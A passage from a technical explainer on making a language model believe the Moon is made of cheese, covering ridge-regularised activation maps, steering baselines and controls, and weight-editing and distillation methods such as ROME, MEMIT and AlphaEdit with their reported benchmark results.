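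A reader also asked about perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive word of a text. Herasymenko replied that it "seems low" in the strong-penalty regime, but gave no number. Even a measured value would be hard to interpret, because repetitive text is easy to predict and the cheese answer is repetitive. Rodríguez and colleagues measured the steered model's perplexity on 20,000 ordinary Wikipedia sentences, used a different model to measure the perplexity of text the steered model wrote, and tested the steered model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For Gemma 2 2B, the maps that cut toxicity to 0.56 per cent raised perplexity from 13.98 to 14.79 on the Wikipedia sentences and from 6.68 to 7.99 on the generated text, and lowered the MMLU score from 53.1 to 51.3. These changes are modest, but the Moon experiment has no comparable figures.

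The most basic control is the same model without the map. "Is the Moon made of cheese?" is a leading question, and a model this small may sometimes agree unprompted, or tell a playful story about the old joke. In the usual procedure, shown in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the model answers each held-out test prompt once with steering and once without, and the score depends on the difference. For the Moon, the test should include "What is the Moon made of?", which doesn't mention cheese.

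The next comparison would be to tell the unsteered Gemma 3 1B to answer as though the Moon were cheese and ask it the same questions. Prompting is a strong baseline because it easily beat the steering methods that Wu and colleagues tested on concepts. If the prompted answers had the same invented history and numbered sections, the "rationalising" would be Gemma's ordinary way of writing about a false premise rather than an effect of ridge regression.

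A random map would test whether the edit depends on cheese. One could shuffle the targets among unrelated sentences, refit the map, and scale it to move activations as far as the real one does. Disturbing a fifth of the model's activations by that much might be enough to make it agree with any leading question.

The post also claims that the matrix does something a constant push cannot. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared the two for ordinary instructions. They gave six models, three of which also read images, the same stories or pictures under two different prompts, such as one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. They then fitted maps from the activations under the first prompt to those under the second. They used each map's output to replace the activation at the prompt's last token, at one layer, and scored the answers on items left out of the fit. A constant push explained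 the largest share of the change and moved the answers substantially. A matrix fitted by ridge regression came closer to the answers that the second prompt would have produced, and much closer to the way that prompt's activations clustered by emotion or other target category. So a matrix can improve on a constant push, at least when the change is from one instruction to another. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test false facts, but their design would suit the Moon experiment well, with maps fitted on some wordings and tested on others alongside a constant push.

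Finally, the comparison between low and high λ needs maps of equal strength. A larger penalty shrinks W, so raising λ changes how far the map moves an activation as well as where it moves it, and the two regimes might differ only in the size of the push. An experimenter can separate these with a dial s:

hₛ = h + s(h′ − h)

At s = 0 nothing changes, and at s = 1 the map applies in full. Before comparing answers across values of λ, one would adjust s for each so that the average distance between hₛ and h was the same. Comparing without this adjustment can be misleading. When Rodríguez and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards everyday concepts, a constant-push method called ITI-C needed a strength of about 5 to match what their maps did at 1. With both strengths set to 1, the maps would have looked far better, but most of that advantage disappeared once each method ran at its best setting.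 Herasymenko has released the code and the datasets, and the fit takes seconds, so anyone with a laptop could run all of these controls.

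## What strong ridge regularisation does to the edit

Much of what a large λ can do to the cheese-Moon map follows from the map's formula. The limits below are derived from that formula, and nobody seems to have checked them against measurements on Gemma 3 1B.

### Solving for the map

Before centring, ridge regression looks for the W and b that minimise

‖Y − XWᵀ − b‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of X is a source activation, the same row of Y is its paired target, and b is added to every row. The penalty applies only to W. For any given W, the best b is therefore the one that makes the average error zero. Putting it back leaves the centred formula given earlier, and setting the derivative of that formula with respect to Wᵀ to zero gives

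(X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)Wᵀ = X̃ᵀỸ

and so Wᵀ = (X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)⁻¹X̃ᵀỸ. The inverse exists for any λ above zero, even when X̃ᵀX̃ has no inverse of its own, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains. That is the usual situation with activations. If there are a hundred sentence pairs and 1,152 numbers in each activation, infinitely many matrices fit the pairs perfectly, and the penalty picks one of them.

In this fact edit, every target sentence mentions cheese and no source sentence does, so the shift shared by all the pairs is the difference between the two averages. Centring moves that shift out of X̃ and Ỹ and into b, which the penalty doesn't affect. W can only describe how sentences on the same side differ from each other, for example when one target mentions cheese dust and another mentions a cheese mine. A larger λ therefore can't bring out the shared cheese signal by reducing noise in W, because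 that signal is in b.

Accidental differences between the paired sentences also end up in b. In the example pair, the cheese sentence has "truth" where the other has "fact". If all the pairs share this difference, b also moves the model from "fact" towards "truth", which might make its answers sound more assertive.

### Which directions survive

To see what λ does to W, we can split the source activations into separate directions with a singular value decomposition, X̃ = USVᵀ. The columns of V are directions at right angles to each other, and each has a singular value s. Its square, s², is the sum over all the source activations of their squared distance from the average along that direction, so s² is large where the activations vary a lot. With centred data these directions are the principal components, as *Ridge Regularization* (2020) notes. Substituting the decomposition into the solution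 gives a formula that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves as a lemma:

Wᵀ = V diag(s/(s² + λ)) UᵀỸ

Without a penalty, the middle term would be 1/s. The penalty therefore multiplies the contribution of each direction by

s²/(s² + λ)

which is also the factor in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018). Here are its values for a strong direction and a weak one:

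| s² | Factor at λ = 10 | Factor at λ = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

At λ = 10 the map uses both directions almost fully. At λ = 1,500 it keeps most of the strong direction and nearly removes the weak one, so a large λ acts as a filter.

Ridge regularisation most strongly shrinks the directions along which the source activations vary least, whatever those directions encode. The experiment's author says that only the main component of meaning survives a strong penalty, but that requires the meaning to lie where the source sentences differ most. The author says only that the two sentences in a pair are close in meaning and differ by a few words, which doesn't establish what varies most from one source sentence to the next. If phrasing varies most, a strong penalty would remove the subtler differences in content first.

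### Why 1,500 has no fixed meaning

A penalty of λ = 1,500 halves the contribution of any direction with s² = 1,500. Such a direction has a variance of 15 if there are 100 source activations, but only 0.15 if there are 10,000. Doubling every activation multiplies s² by four, so λ must also be four times as large to give the same W. If activations are larger in some layers than in others, using a single λ for the whole model therefore regularises some layers more strongly than others.

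There are several ways to choose a penalty that carries over better from one dataset to another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used ridge regression to map vectors for words from one model to another. They set λ to a constant λ₀ times the average squared length of the centred source vectors, and chose λ₀ by testing the map on words left out of the fit. This adjusts for the vectors' length but not their number. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) suggests making λ proportional to the square root of the number of samples. In *Fractional ridge regression* (2020), the user specifies how much the penalty should shrink the overall size of the solution, instead of specifying λ. If the cheese-Moon experiment had reported this shrinkage, another experimenter could look for the same regime with different prompts or a different model.

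### The limit of a very large penalty

As λ grows, every shrinkage factor falls towards zero. Wᵀ approaches X̃ᵀỸ/λ, so W eventually vanishes. What remains depends on what the regression predicts.

Suppose it predicts the target activation itself. Then

h′ = μᵧ + (h − μₓ)Wᵀ → μᵧ

and every steered coordinate takes its average value from the cheese sentences, for every token of every prompt. *yaglm* (2021), a paper on a statistics package, relies on the same behaviour when it treats the constant term as roughly the average outcome once the coefficients are small.

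Now suppose it predicts the displacement Y − X, which the code then adds to h. In that case

h′ = h + (μᵧ − μₓ) + (h − μₓ)Wᵀ → h + (μᵧ − μₓ)

and what remains is the ordinary difference-of-means vector.

Suppose one coordinate averages 2 in the source sentences and 5 in the targets, and the unpenalised slope is 0.5. For an activation of 4, predicting the target and predicting the displacement both give 6 without a penalty. With the weak direction's factor of 0.03, predicting the target gives 5.03 and predicting the displacement gives 6.97. In the limit of a strong penalty, predicting the target replaces any activation with 5, while predicting the displacement adds 3 to it. An activation of 4 then becomes 5 or 7, and an activation of −10 becomes 5 or −7.

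In both limits the intervention no longer depends on context. But the experiment's stated reason for using a matrix was that a fixed vector applies the same force to every token regardless of context. Raising λ gradually removes the matrix's advantage, and working out how much remains at λ = 1,500 requires knowing the singular values.

The forum post describes fitting W and b to map source activations X to target activations Y, then applying h′ = hWᵀ + b without adding h back. Read literally, this is the version that overwrites h. The code in the released notebook can confirm this, because it shows whether the fit targets Y or Y − X and whether the result replaces h or is added to it.

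The overwriting version also loses context at small values of λ. For any λ above zero, W is exactly zero along directions in which the source activations didn't vary. If all the source sentences are about the Moon, the features that distinguish the Moon from Mars vary little among them, so W barely responds to those features. On a sentence about Mars, the map would then give the steered coordinates values close to those for the Moon. The displacement version would keep the information about Mars, but it would also push the activations towards cheese.

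Fluent answers don't rule out the overwriting limit, because the cheese map steered only about a fifth of the 1,152 numbers on average. The other four-fifths could still carry the question and the text so far. If a map set all 1,152 to constants after the last layer, the model would make the same prediction at every position and couldn't write a sentence.

Both limits depend on what the penalty pulls the map towards. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives each steered number its own scale and shift, and penalises moving the scale away from 1 or the shift away from 0. A very strong penalty therefore leaves the activations unchanged. The cheese-Moon regression does not penalise the shift, so the edit persists however large λ becomes.

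### When a constant push is the best map

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant push is the best affine map for a different problem from the cheese-Moon regression. The problem involves two groups of texts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. The map must make the source group's average activation equal to the target group's while moving the source group's activations as little as possible, in average squared distance. The solution is W = I and b = μᵧ − μₓ, which adds the difference between the target average μᵧ and the source average μₓ to every source activation.

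The reason is short. Once b has matched the averages, the average squared movement is

‖μᵧ − μₓ‖² + E‖(W − I)(h − μₓ)‖²

where E is the average over the source group, and (W − I) multiplies a column vector. The first term is the same for every W. The second is zero when W is the identity, so any stretching or rotation only adds movement. The solution is unique if the source activations vary in every direction. If they don't, W can do anything along the directions in which they never vary.

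Paired regression fits a map to bring each activation close to its own target, whereas Singh and colleagues have no pairs and try to keep each activation close to where it began. Their proof therefore doesn't show that a matrix is useless for predicting paired targets. Penalising the displacement matrix penalises the distance between the whole map and the identity, so their result matches the large-λ limit of the displacement version, but not that of the overwriting version, where W goes to zero.

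When Singh and colleagues also required the covariances to match, they got the same matrix formula that SAKE uses. They tested both maps on GPT-2 large, at the last layer. With 25 continuations per prompt, the average toxicity of the most toxic one fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the constant push and to 0.29 with the matrix. Perplexity rose from 24.66 to 28.00 with the constant push and to 30.7 with the matrix, so the matrix reduced toxicity more but made the text somewhat less natural. The code steered only activations that were closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. The cheese map has no comparable test.

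That test helps explain why a constant push comes out best. The proof assumes that something else decides which activations to steer, so the map never has to protect unrelated text. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, use one map for everything. They label texts by whether they contain a source concept and whether they contain a target concept. Their map must give the source label the covariance with the activations that the target label used to have, while moving activations as little as possible across the whole dataset. For one pair of concepts, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, their solution simplifies to

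h′ = h + g(h)(c₂ − c₁)

g(h) = c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ are the covariances of the activations with the source and target labels, and μ is the average activation over the dataset. The direction of the push is fixed, but g(h) sets its size by measuring how strongly the activation resembles the source concept. An average activation doesn't move at all. So a matrix can provide a simple address as well as a write, if the fit includes enough unrelated text. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated Σ from 50,000 samples. The cheese-Moon regression used only sentences about the Moon, so nothing in its fit rewarded leaving other subjects alone.

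MidSteer's experiments on the image generator SDXL show the benefit of the address. MidSteer and ordinary steering were about equally good at turning horses into motorcycles. But when the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, ordinary steering tended to produce horses, and the score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 52.9. With MidSteer it stayed at 70.7. Ordinary steering here means reversing the activation's component along a concept direction, which swaps the two concepts both ways, so the result doesn't apply directly to steering that adds a constant vector. None of these experiments tried to change a fact.

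A very strong penalty can be harmless. Murphy and Brostow point out that W approaches the cross-covariance divided by λ, as in the derivation above. In their maps from image classifiers to language models, a penalty close to that limit did best on held-out data. Extending the range of candidate penalties up to and including infinity changed the steering effect, about 3.66 on a log-odds scale, by only 0.001. A strong penalty could work there because they rescaled each mapped vector before using it, so its direction survived although W had shrunk almost to zero. If the cheese-Moon code applies h′ = hWᵀ + b as written, it doesn't rescale anything, and h′ approaches b as W shrinks.

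### Rival explanations of the rationalising

The experiment's author attributes the model's fluent defence of a cheese Moon to noise reduction, which could explain part of the change. With few pairs and a weak penalty, W can fit incidental features of particular sentences. On new text, this would move the activations erratically from one token to the next, which might well produce output such as "rock... I mean cheese". But less noise doesn't explain why the model cites ancient Greek astronomers in support of the claim.

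Weaker steering might also restore fluency. Gaintseva and colleagues tried to steer the chat version of Llama 2 7B from toxicity towards helpfulness, and had another model score how well the outputs preserved four unrelated concepts, such as mathematics and politeness. With ordinary steering at strength 3, the score was 8.45 out of 10, almost the same as without steering. At strength 5 it was 3.11, and toxicity was no lower.

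This explanation fits only the displacement version, in which a larger λ reduces the displacement. In the overwriting version, a larger λ probably moves activations further. The two sentences in each pair are nearly identical, so the unpenalised matrix should mostly preserve the differences from one pair to the next. Shrinking the matrix towards zero erases those differences, which moves activations beyond the shift from metal to cheese.

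A strong penalty could still make the push steadier. When the penalty is weak, the model's tendency towards "rock" passes through W and can alter the steered coordinates. A strong penalty keeps those coordinates near the cheese average whatever the model has just written, so the model has less opportunity to correct itself. This would explain why the contradictions stop, even if the map represents cheese no better than before.

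Gemma's usual way of explaining an answer could account for the headings and the invented history, but not for the effect of λ. The simplest reading of the one transcript is that steadier steering keeps "cheese" in the text, and Gemma's usual way of explaining produces the rest.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the layers and steered coordinates the same and matching the average size of the movement, as in the comparison of λ values described earlier. It would need these conditions:

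- the strong-penalty map
- the constant that this map approaches, with W removed entirely
- the weak-penalty map
- the weak-penalty map with its displacement averaged over the tokens so far, which makes it steady without refitting it
- no map, but with the steered answer's opening sentence already in place

Each condition should produce several dozen answers to each question. Graders who don't know which condition an answer came from should record separately whether it says cheese, whether it contradicts itself and whether it offers reasons.

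If the constant did as well as the strong-penalty map, W would contribute nothing, and "filtering" would just mean deleting the matrix. If the strong-penalty map did better on wordings left out of the fit, that would support the author's explanation, because something useful would have survived in W. If averaging stopped the weak-penalty map's contradictions, steadiness would be the likely cause. If the unsteered model produced the same sort of invented history from the same opening, no special effect of ridge regression would be needed to explain the rationalising.

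The questions should include "Is the Moon made of rock?" as well as the original one about cheese. A model that merely agrees with leading questions would answer yes to both, while a model with a working edit should answer no to the one about rock.

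## Penalties that protect other knowledge

A plain ridge penalty limits only the size of the fitted matrix. It penalizes a change of a given size equally whether the model uses the affected direction in almost every sentence or hardly ever. To change a model's beliefs about the Moon without changing its beliefs about Mars, an editor needs a penalty that also depends on what else the model uses those directions for. Researchers have built such penalties for steering and for edits to weights. Most of them need a sample of the model's ordinary activations, usually collected by running it on general text.

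### Weighting a change by how much the model uses the direction

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, treat a model's features as directions in activation space. If steering moves an activation from h to x, a feature with direction f changes by f · (x − h). They average the square of this change over all the features except the target, and call the result collateral damage:

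damage = (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

Here Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so Σ is estimated from activations. The estimate is the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, with each activation h scaled to length 1. This matrix is then divided by its largest eigenvalue, so that the most heavily used direction has a weight of 1.

Suppose the weight is 1 along one eigenvector of Σ, a heavily used direction, and 0.01 along another, a little-used one. The penalty for a shift of length 0.2 is then 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 along the first and 0.2² × 0.01 = 0.0004 along the second. A penalty on squared length alone would be 0.04 for both.

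The cheapest change is no change at all, so the method, COAST, has to force some steering. It requires x to have a chosen cosine c with the target direction d:

minimise (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h) subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = c

The permitted activations lie on a sphere at a fixed "latitude" relative to d. COAST rotates h by the shortest route to that latitude, moves along it in whichever direction lowers the damage fastest, and then restores the activation's original length. Nguyen and colleagues prove that moving along the latitude in infinitely small steps would reach the lowest possible damage, but they take only one step in their experiments.

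The experiments steered four chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, towards a single behaviour. They measured how often the behaviour appeared and the models' accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the damage score's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on every benchmark. This is weaker support for Σ than it looks, because the points come from steering at different strengths. Any measure that grows with strength, including the plain length of the shift, might correlate with accuracy about as well.

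At the same rate of steering success, COAST's accuracy was up to 20 per cent higher than that of ActAdd, the vector addition described earlier. But Slerp, which does only the initial rotation and doesn't use Σ, did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over steering strengths, they differed by at most 0.33 points in accuracy and about 2 points in steering success, and neither was better on all four models. So most of the gain over ActAdd probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed and choosing c separately for each token, which COAST and Slerp both do. One step may also be too few to show how much Σ can help.

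Nguyen and colleagues choose c by multiplying a global setting between −1 and 1 by the size of the activation's existing cosine with d. Steering can therefore weaken or reverse a feature but never strengthen it. This suited the behaviour they studied, but it is a problem for editing facts. When a model is about to write "rock", its activation may have almost no component along a "cheese" direction, and the rule would keep that component small. They did not test changing a fact, and anyone editing a model's belief about what the Moon is made of would at least have to replace this rule.

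### ROME and MEMIT

Weight-editing methods used this sort of weighting years earlier. A feed-forward layer contains two matrices, and these methods treat the second, W, as a store of associations that maps a key k to a value Wk. The locate-then-edit methods ROME and MEMIT take the key from the subject's token, such as "Moon". They find a new value that makes the model continue with "cheese", then change W so that the key produces that value.

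*A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, a 2024 paper on how the two methods relate, describes both as a compromise between memorising new facts and preserving old ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly. MEMIT allows some error, which lets it fit many edits together. With the keys of the edited facts as the columns of K₁ and their new values as the columns of V₁, its update is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

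where C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. If C were the identity matrix, this would be ridge regression with a penalty on the distance from the unedited W.

For a single edit in a single layer, the formula simplifies to

Δ = r k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ + λ)

where r = v₁ − Wk₁ is the change the editor wants. Setting λ to zero gives ROME's exact update. For any other λ, the edited key receives only a fraction of r:

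k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁ + λ)

The edit's effect on an unrelated key k is proportional to k₁ᵀC⁻¹k divided by the same denominator. Raising λ therefore shrinks the edit and its side effects by the same proportion. A single edit is selective because C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions common among ordinary keys.

*Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) ran MEMIT with λ = 15,000 on GPT-J and 4,000 on LLaMA, estimating C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Averaged over the keys used to estimate C, kᵀC⁻¹k equals the number of entries in a key, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. A key with that average value would get 16,384/(15,000 + 16,384), or about 52 per cent, of the intended change in one layer. MEMIT edits six layers of GPT-J, so the other layers can supply some of the rest. In a large batch, K₁K₁ᵀ grows with the number of edits while λC stays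 the same, so the protection becomes weaker relative to the edits.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT and claimed that it handled a hundred times as many edits as other methods with "excellent specificity", meaning that other facts stayed the same. But when *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made 2,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, the score for neighbouring facts fell continuously with both ROME and MEMIT.

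### Damage to general abilities

Editing can damage a model's general abilities as well as its knowledge of neighbouring facts. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B, then tested the edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Performance fluctuated and drifted downwards as ROME edits accumulated, and with MEMIT it usually fell as the batch of edits grew. With KN, a method that changes individual neurons, one edit brought performance on every task close to zero.

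They attributed the damage to overfitting, since the edits changed the weights more than the new facts required. Their remedy, RECT, compares each entry of the update with the weight it modifies:

relative change = |Δᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|

RECT keeps the k per cent of entries in the weight update with the largest relative change and sets the others to zero. Gu and colleagues report that this preserved over 94 per cent of editing performance and greatly reduced the side effects. RECT uses no reference data, so, like ridge, it limits the update without measuring which other facts depend on the weights it still changes.

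### AlphaEdit: forbidding some directions

MEMIT makes it expensive to disturb ordinary keys. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out. They collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia as the columns of K₀, and find the directions that these keys don't use. If P projects onto those directions, then PK₀ = 0, and any update of the form ΔP satisfies

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The preserved keys produce exactly the values they produced before, however large Δ is. AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimises

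‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term is an ordinary ridge penalty, and the last one protects new facts from later edits.

In practice the guarantee is approximate. With 100,000 keys, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is at most 0.01. The projection also restricts the edit. With no earlier edits to protect, a single edit achieves this fraction of its intended change:

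‖Pk₁‖² / (‖Pk₁‖² + 1)

If the Moon's key consists entirely of directions that the preserved facts use, Pk₁ is zero and AlphaEdit can't install the cheese at all.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Efficacy and generalization here are each the percentage of prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so random choice would score about 50%.

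| Method | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Llama 3 8B | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| RECT | Llama 3 8B | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| Unedited | GPT-J | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
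| RECT | GPT-J | 98.8 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best of these methods, but its locality score on Llama 3 still fell by 22 points. Its projection protects the sampled facts, while CounterFact tests neighbouring ones. Llama 3 kept its original performance on general tasks through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, whereas the other methods had brought its scores close to zero by about 2,000 edits.

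### What later tests found

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code. At 2,000 edits, they got almost the same efficacy, generalization and locality as the original paper on all three of its models. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.8 and locality fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. It failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3, with efficacies of 45 and 49. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward output after the edited matrix, which would break AlphaEdit's assumption that the update adds directly to the residual stream. The Phi-3 result may be a problem with the test, because the unedited model already chose between old and new answers almost at random.

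They then continued to 10,000 edits. Efficacy changed as follows:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the available directions, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-J had almost fully recovered after 5,000 more. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability, with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

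Suresh and Hariharan's most worrying result is that the models that scored well after 2,000 edits wrote incoherent text, which a comparison of two answers' probabilities can't detect. A faulty text-generation function seemed to be part of the cause, and replacing it brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones. The edited models remained incoherent, though, and they could not establish whether the editing or the code was responsible.

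In their 2026 comparison with ALOE, Li and colleagues used a stricter test that required the model to generate the new answer exactly. After 839 CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B, MEMIT's efficacy was 0.056 and AlphaEdit's was 0.821. AlphaEdit's generalization was only 0.129, and its locality was 0.838. On Llama 3.1 8B, as noted earlier, AlphaEdit instead had high generalization and low locality. The fixed cut-off of 0.01 might contribute to this difference because, like a fixed λ, it allows different amounts of change in models whose keys differ in size.

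Most of this damage builds up over hundreds or thousands of edits. Making a model believe that the Moon is made of cheese takes only one, and in tests by Scialanga and colleagues, ROME's locality was much higher for single edits than for many.

### Protecting the text a model writes

Incoherent text was already a known risk of finetuning on short facts. If training rewards only the answer "cheese", the model can learn to produce "cheese" everywhere. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call SAUL*, address this through the training text, without adding a penalty term. Their method, SAUL, follows each new fact with a random true one, as in "The Moon is made of cheese. Lima is the capital of Peru." It minimises

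−log p(o, a | s, r)

where s and r are the subject and relation in the prompt, o is the new answer and a is the random true sentence. The model has to finish the false statement and then continue with normal, accurate text. A KL penalty during distillation, covered in the next section, restrains the model's outputs more directly.

Wang and colleagues tested SAUL on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. Their editing score combines efficacy, generalization and locality. They measure fluency by the variety of word sequences in the generated text, so repetition lowers it.

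| Training | Editing score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| New facts only | 62.4 | 452.1 |
| New facts, with random facts and rewordings as separate examples | 86.6 | 208.7 |
| SAUL | 87.7 | 600.7 |
| SAUL with added rewordings | 87.5 | 447.6 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 619.9 |

Adding random facts and rewordings as separate examples improved the editing score but made the model's output more repetitive. One model trained this way was supposed to say that a Melbourne railway line was in Singapore, but it wrote "Melbourne Melbourne Melbourne". Joining the sentences fixed most of the repetition, although MEMIT remained slightly more fluent. The 2026 comparisons by Suresh and Hariharan and by Li and colleagues include neither SAUL nor RECT, so the evidence for both methods comes from 2024 results with models that are now old.

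### What the reference data leave out

A penalty can protect only what its reference data represent, and an average over general text gives little weight to rare knowledge. Suppose a direction that separates the Moon from Mars has a value of 0.5 on one token in 10,000 and zero elsewhere. Its average square is 0.5²/10,000 = 0.000025. A direction with a value of 0.05 on every token has an average square of 0.0025, so COAST would penalize changes to it a hundred times more heavily. An editor who wants to protect knowledge about Mars should therefore add many sentences about Mars to the reference text. Nguyen and colleagues note that users can choose reference text that reflects their priorities.

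Adding reference text can interfere with the edit. For example, if the text includes accounts of the Apollo astronauts collecting rock, the penalty discourages changes to facts that may fall within the edit's scope. The editor has to decide the scope before collecting the data in order to remove those sentences.

Better data can't protect one fact from an edit to another when both prompts use the same key. A model has the same activation at "Moon" in "The Moon is made of" and "The Moon orbits", because it hasn't yet processed the words that follow. ROME and MEMIT change the value produced at that token, so both prompts receive the same change. Protecting the key for one would block the edit for the other, so later layers have to separate them. Edits can also spread too little. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, "The Space Needle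 is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

When old and new facts share directions, protecting the old facts weakens the edit. In the formulas for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the edit then makes a smaller fraction of the intended change. In the GPT-J results, RECT scored nearly 9 points higher than MEMIT on locality but nearly 9 points lower on generalization. A weakened edit, like a weak steering push, can work on the original prompt but fail when the prompt is reworded.

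ALOE's gates reduce the conflict. The method also penalizes writes to unrelated activations, but removing that penalty changed each score by at most half a point. Calibrating the gates raised locality by 96.5 points and slightly reduced generalization. When a gate is fully closed on unrelated prompts, it leaves almost no writes there to penalize.

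## Writing the edit into the weights by distillation

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit calculate a weight change from a formula, and each relies on a theory of where the model stores a fact. Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher model that already outputs the new fact, so it doesn't need such a theory.

### The teacher, the student and the loss

The teacher and the student usually start with identical weights, but only the teacher has the new fact in its prompt or a steering vector in its activations. Both models receive the same question and partial answer. Training keeps the teacher's weights fixed and adjusts the student's until its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

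Training on questions about the Moon alone would leave the student free to change its answers about everything else. The editor can therefore add a second set of prompts, from outside the scope of the edit, on which the student has to match the original model:

L(θ) = E_in KL(p_T ‖ p_θ) + β E_out KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

Here p_T, p₀ and p_θ are the next-token probabilities of the teacher, the original model and the student. E_in and E_out are averages over the prompts inside and outside the scope, and β is the weight on the E_out term. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when p and q are the same.

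The second term uses the original model because the teacher may be wrong outside the scope. A steering vector pushes towards "cheese" on questions about Mars too, unless something switches it off. With a prompted teacher, the sentence about the Moon need not, in principle, affect answers about Mars, but in small models it often does. Inside the scope, the student learns the teacher's errors too. If the teacher were built with the cheese-Moon map from Herasymenko's experiment, the student would learn its "layered, layered explanation" along with the new fact.

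Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) explain in *Learning by Distilling Context* why it helps to match the teacher's probabilities instead of training on its sampled words. A sampled "cheese" is the same training example whether the teacher gave it a probability of 0.90 or 0.51, and training on single words makes the updates noisy. Storing probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens takes a lot of memory, so they approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

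### What a larger β can achieve

Suppose the teacher gives "cheese" a probability of 0.90 after "The Moon is made of", and the original model gives it 0.01 after "Mars is made of". Suppose also that the student cannot tell the two prompts apart, so it has to give the same distribution q to both. The part of the loss that depends on q is

−Σ (p_T + βp₀) log q

which is smallest when q is the weighted average (p_T + βp₀)/(1 + β). The student's probability for "cheese" is then

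(0.90 + 0.01β)/(1 + β)

At β = 1 this is 0.455, so the student is nearly undecided about both the Moon and Mars. At β = 9 it is 0.099, so the student mostly regains its original belief about Mars but also loses most of the edit.

A student that can distinguish the prompts gives 0.90 on one and 0.01 on the other, which makes both loss terms zero for any β. A larger β can therefore protect other knowledge without weakening the edit, but only to the extent that the student can distinguish the two sets of prompts. Where it can't, a larger β protects other knowledge but weakens the edit.

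A student that can learn only a constant push after the last layer can't separate the Moon prompt from the Mars prompt. If the original model also gives "cheese" a probability of 0.01 on the Moon prompt, the student has to raise the log-odds of "cheese" by about 6.8 there and leave them unchanged on the Mars prompt, but a constant push raises both by the same amount. Training the weights lets the student separate the prompts, because its layers can respond to the word "Moon".

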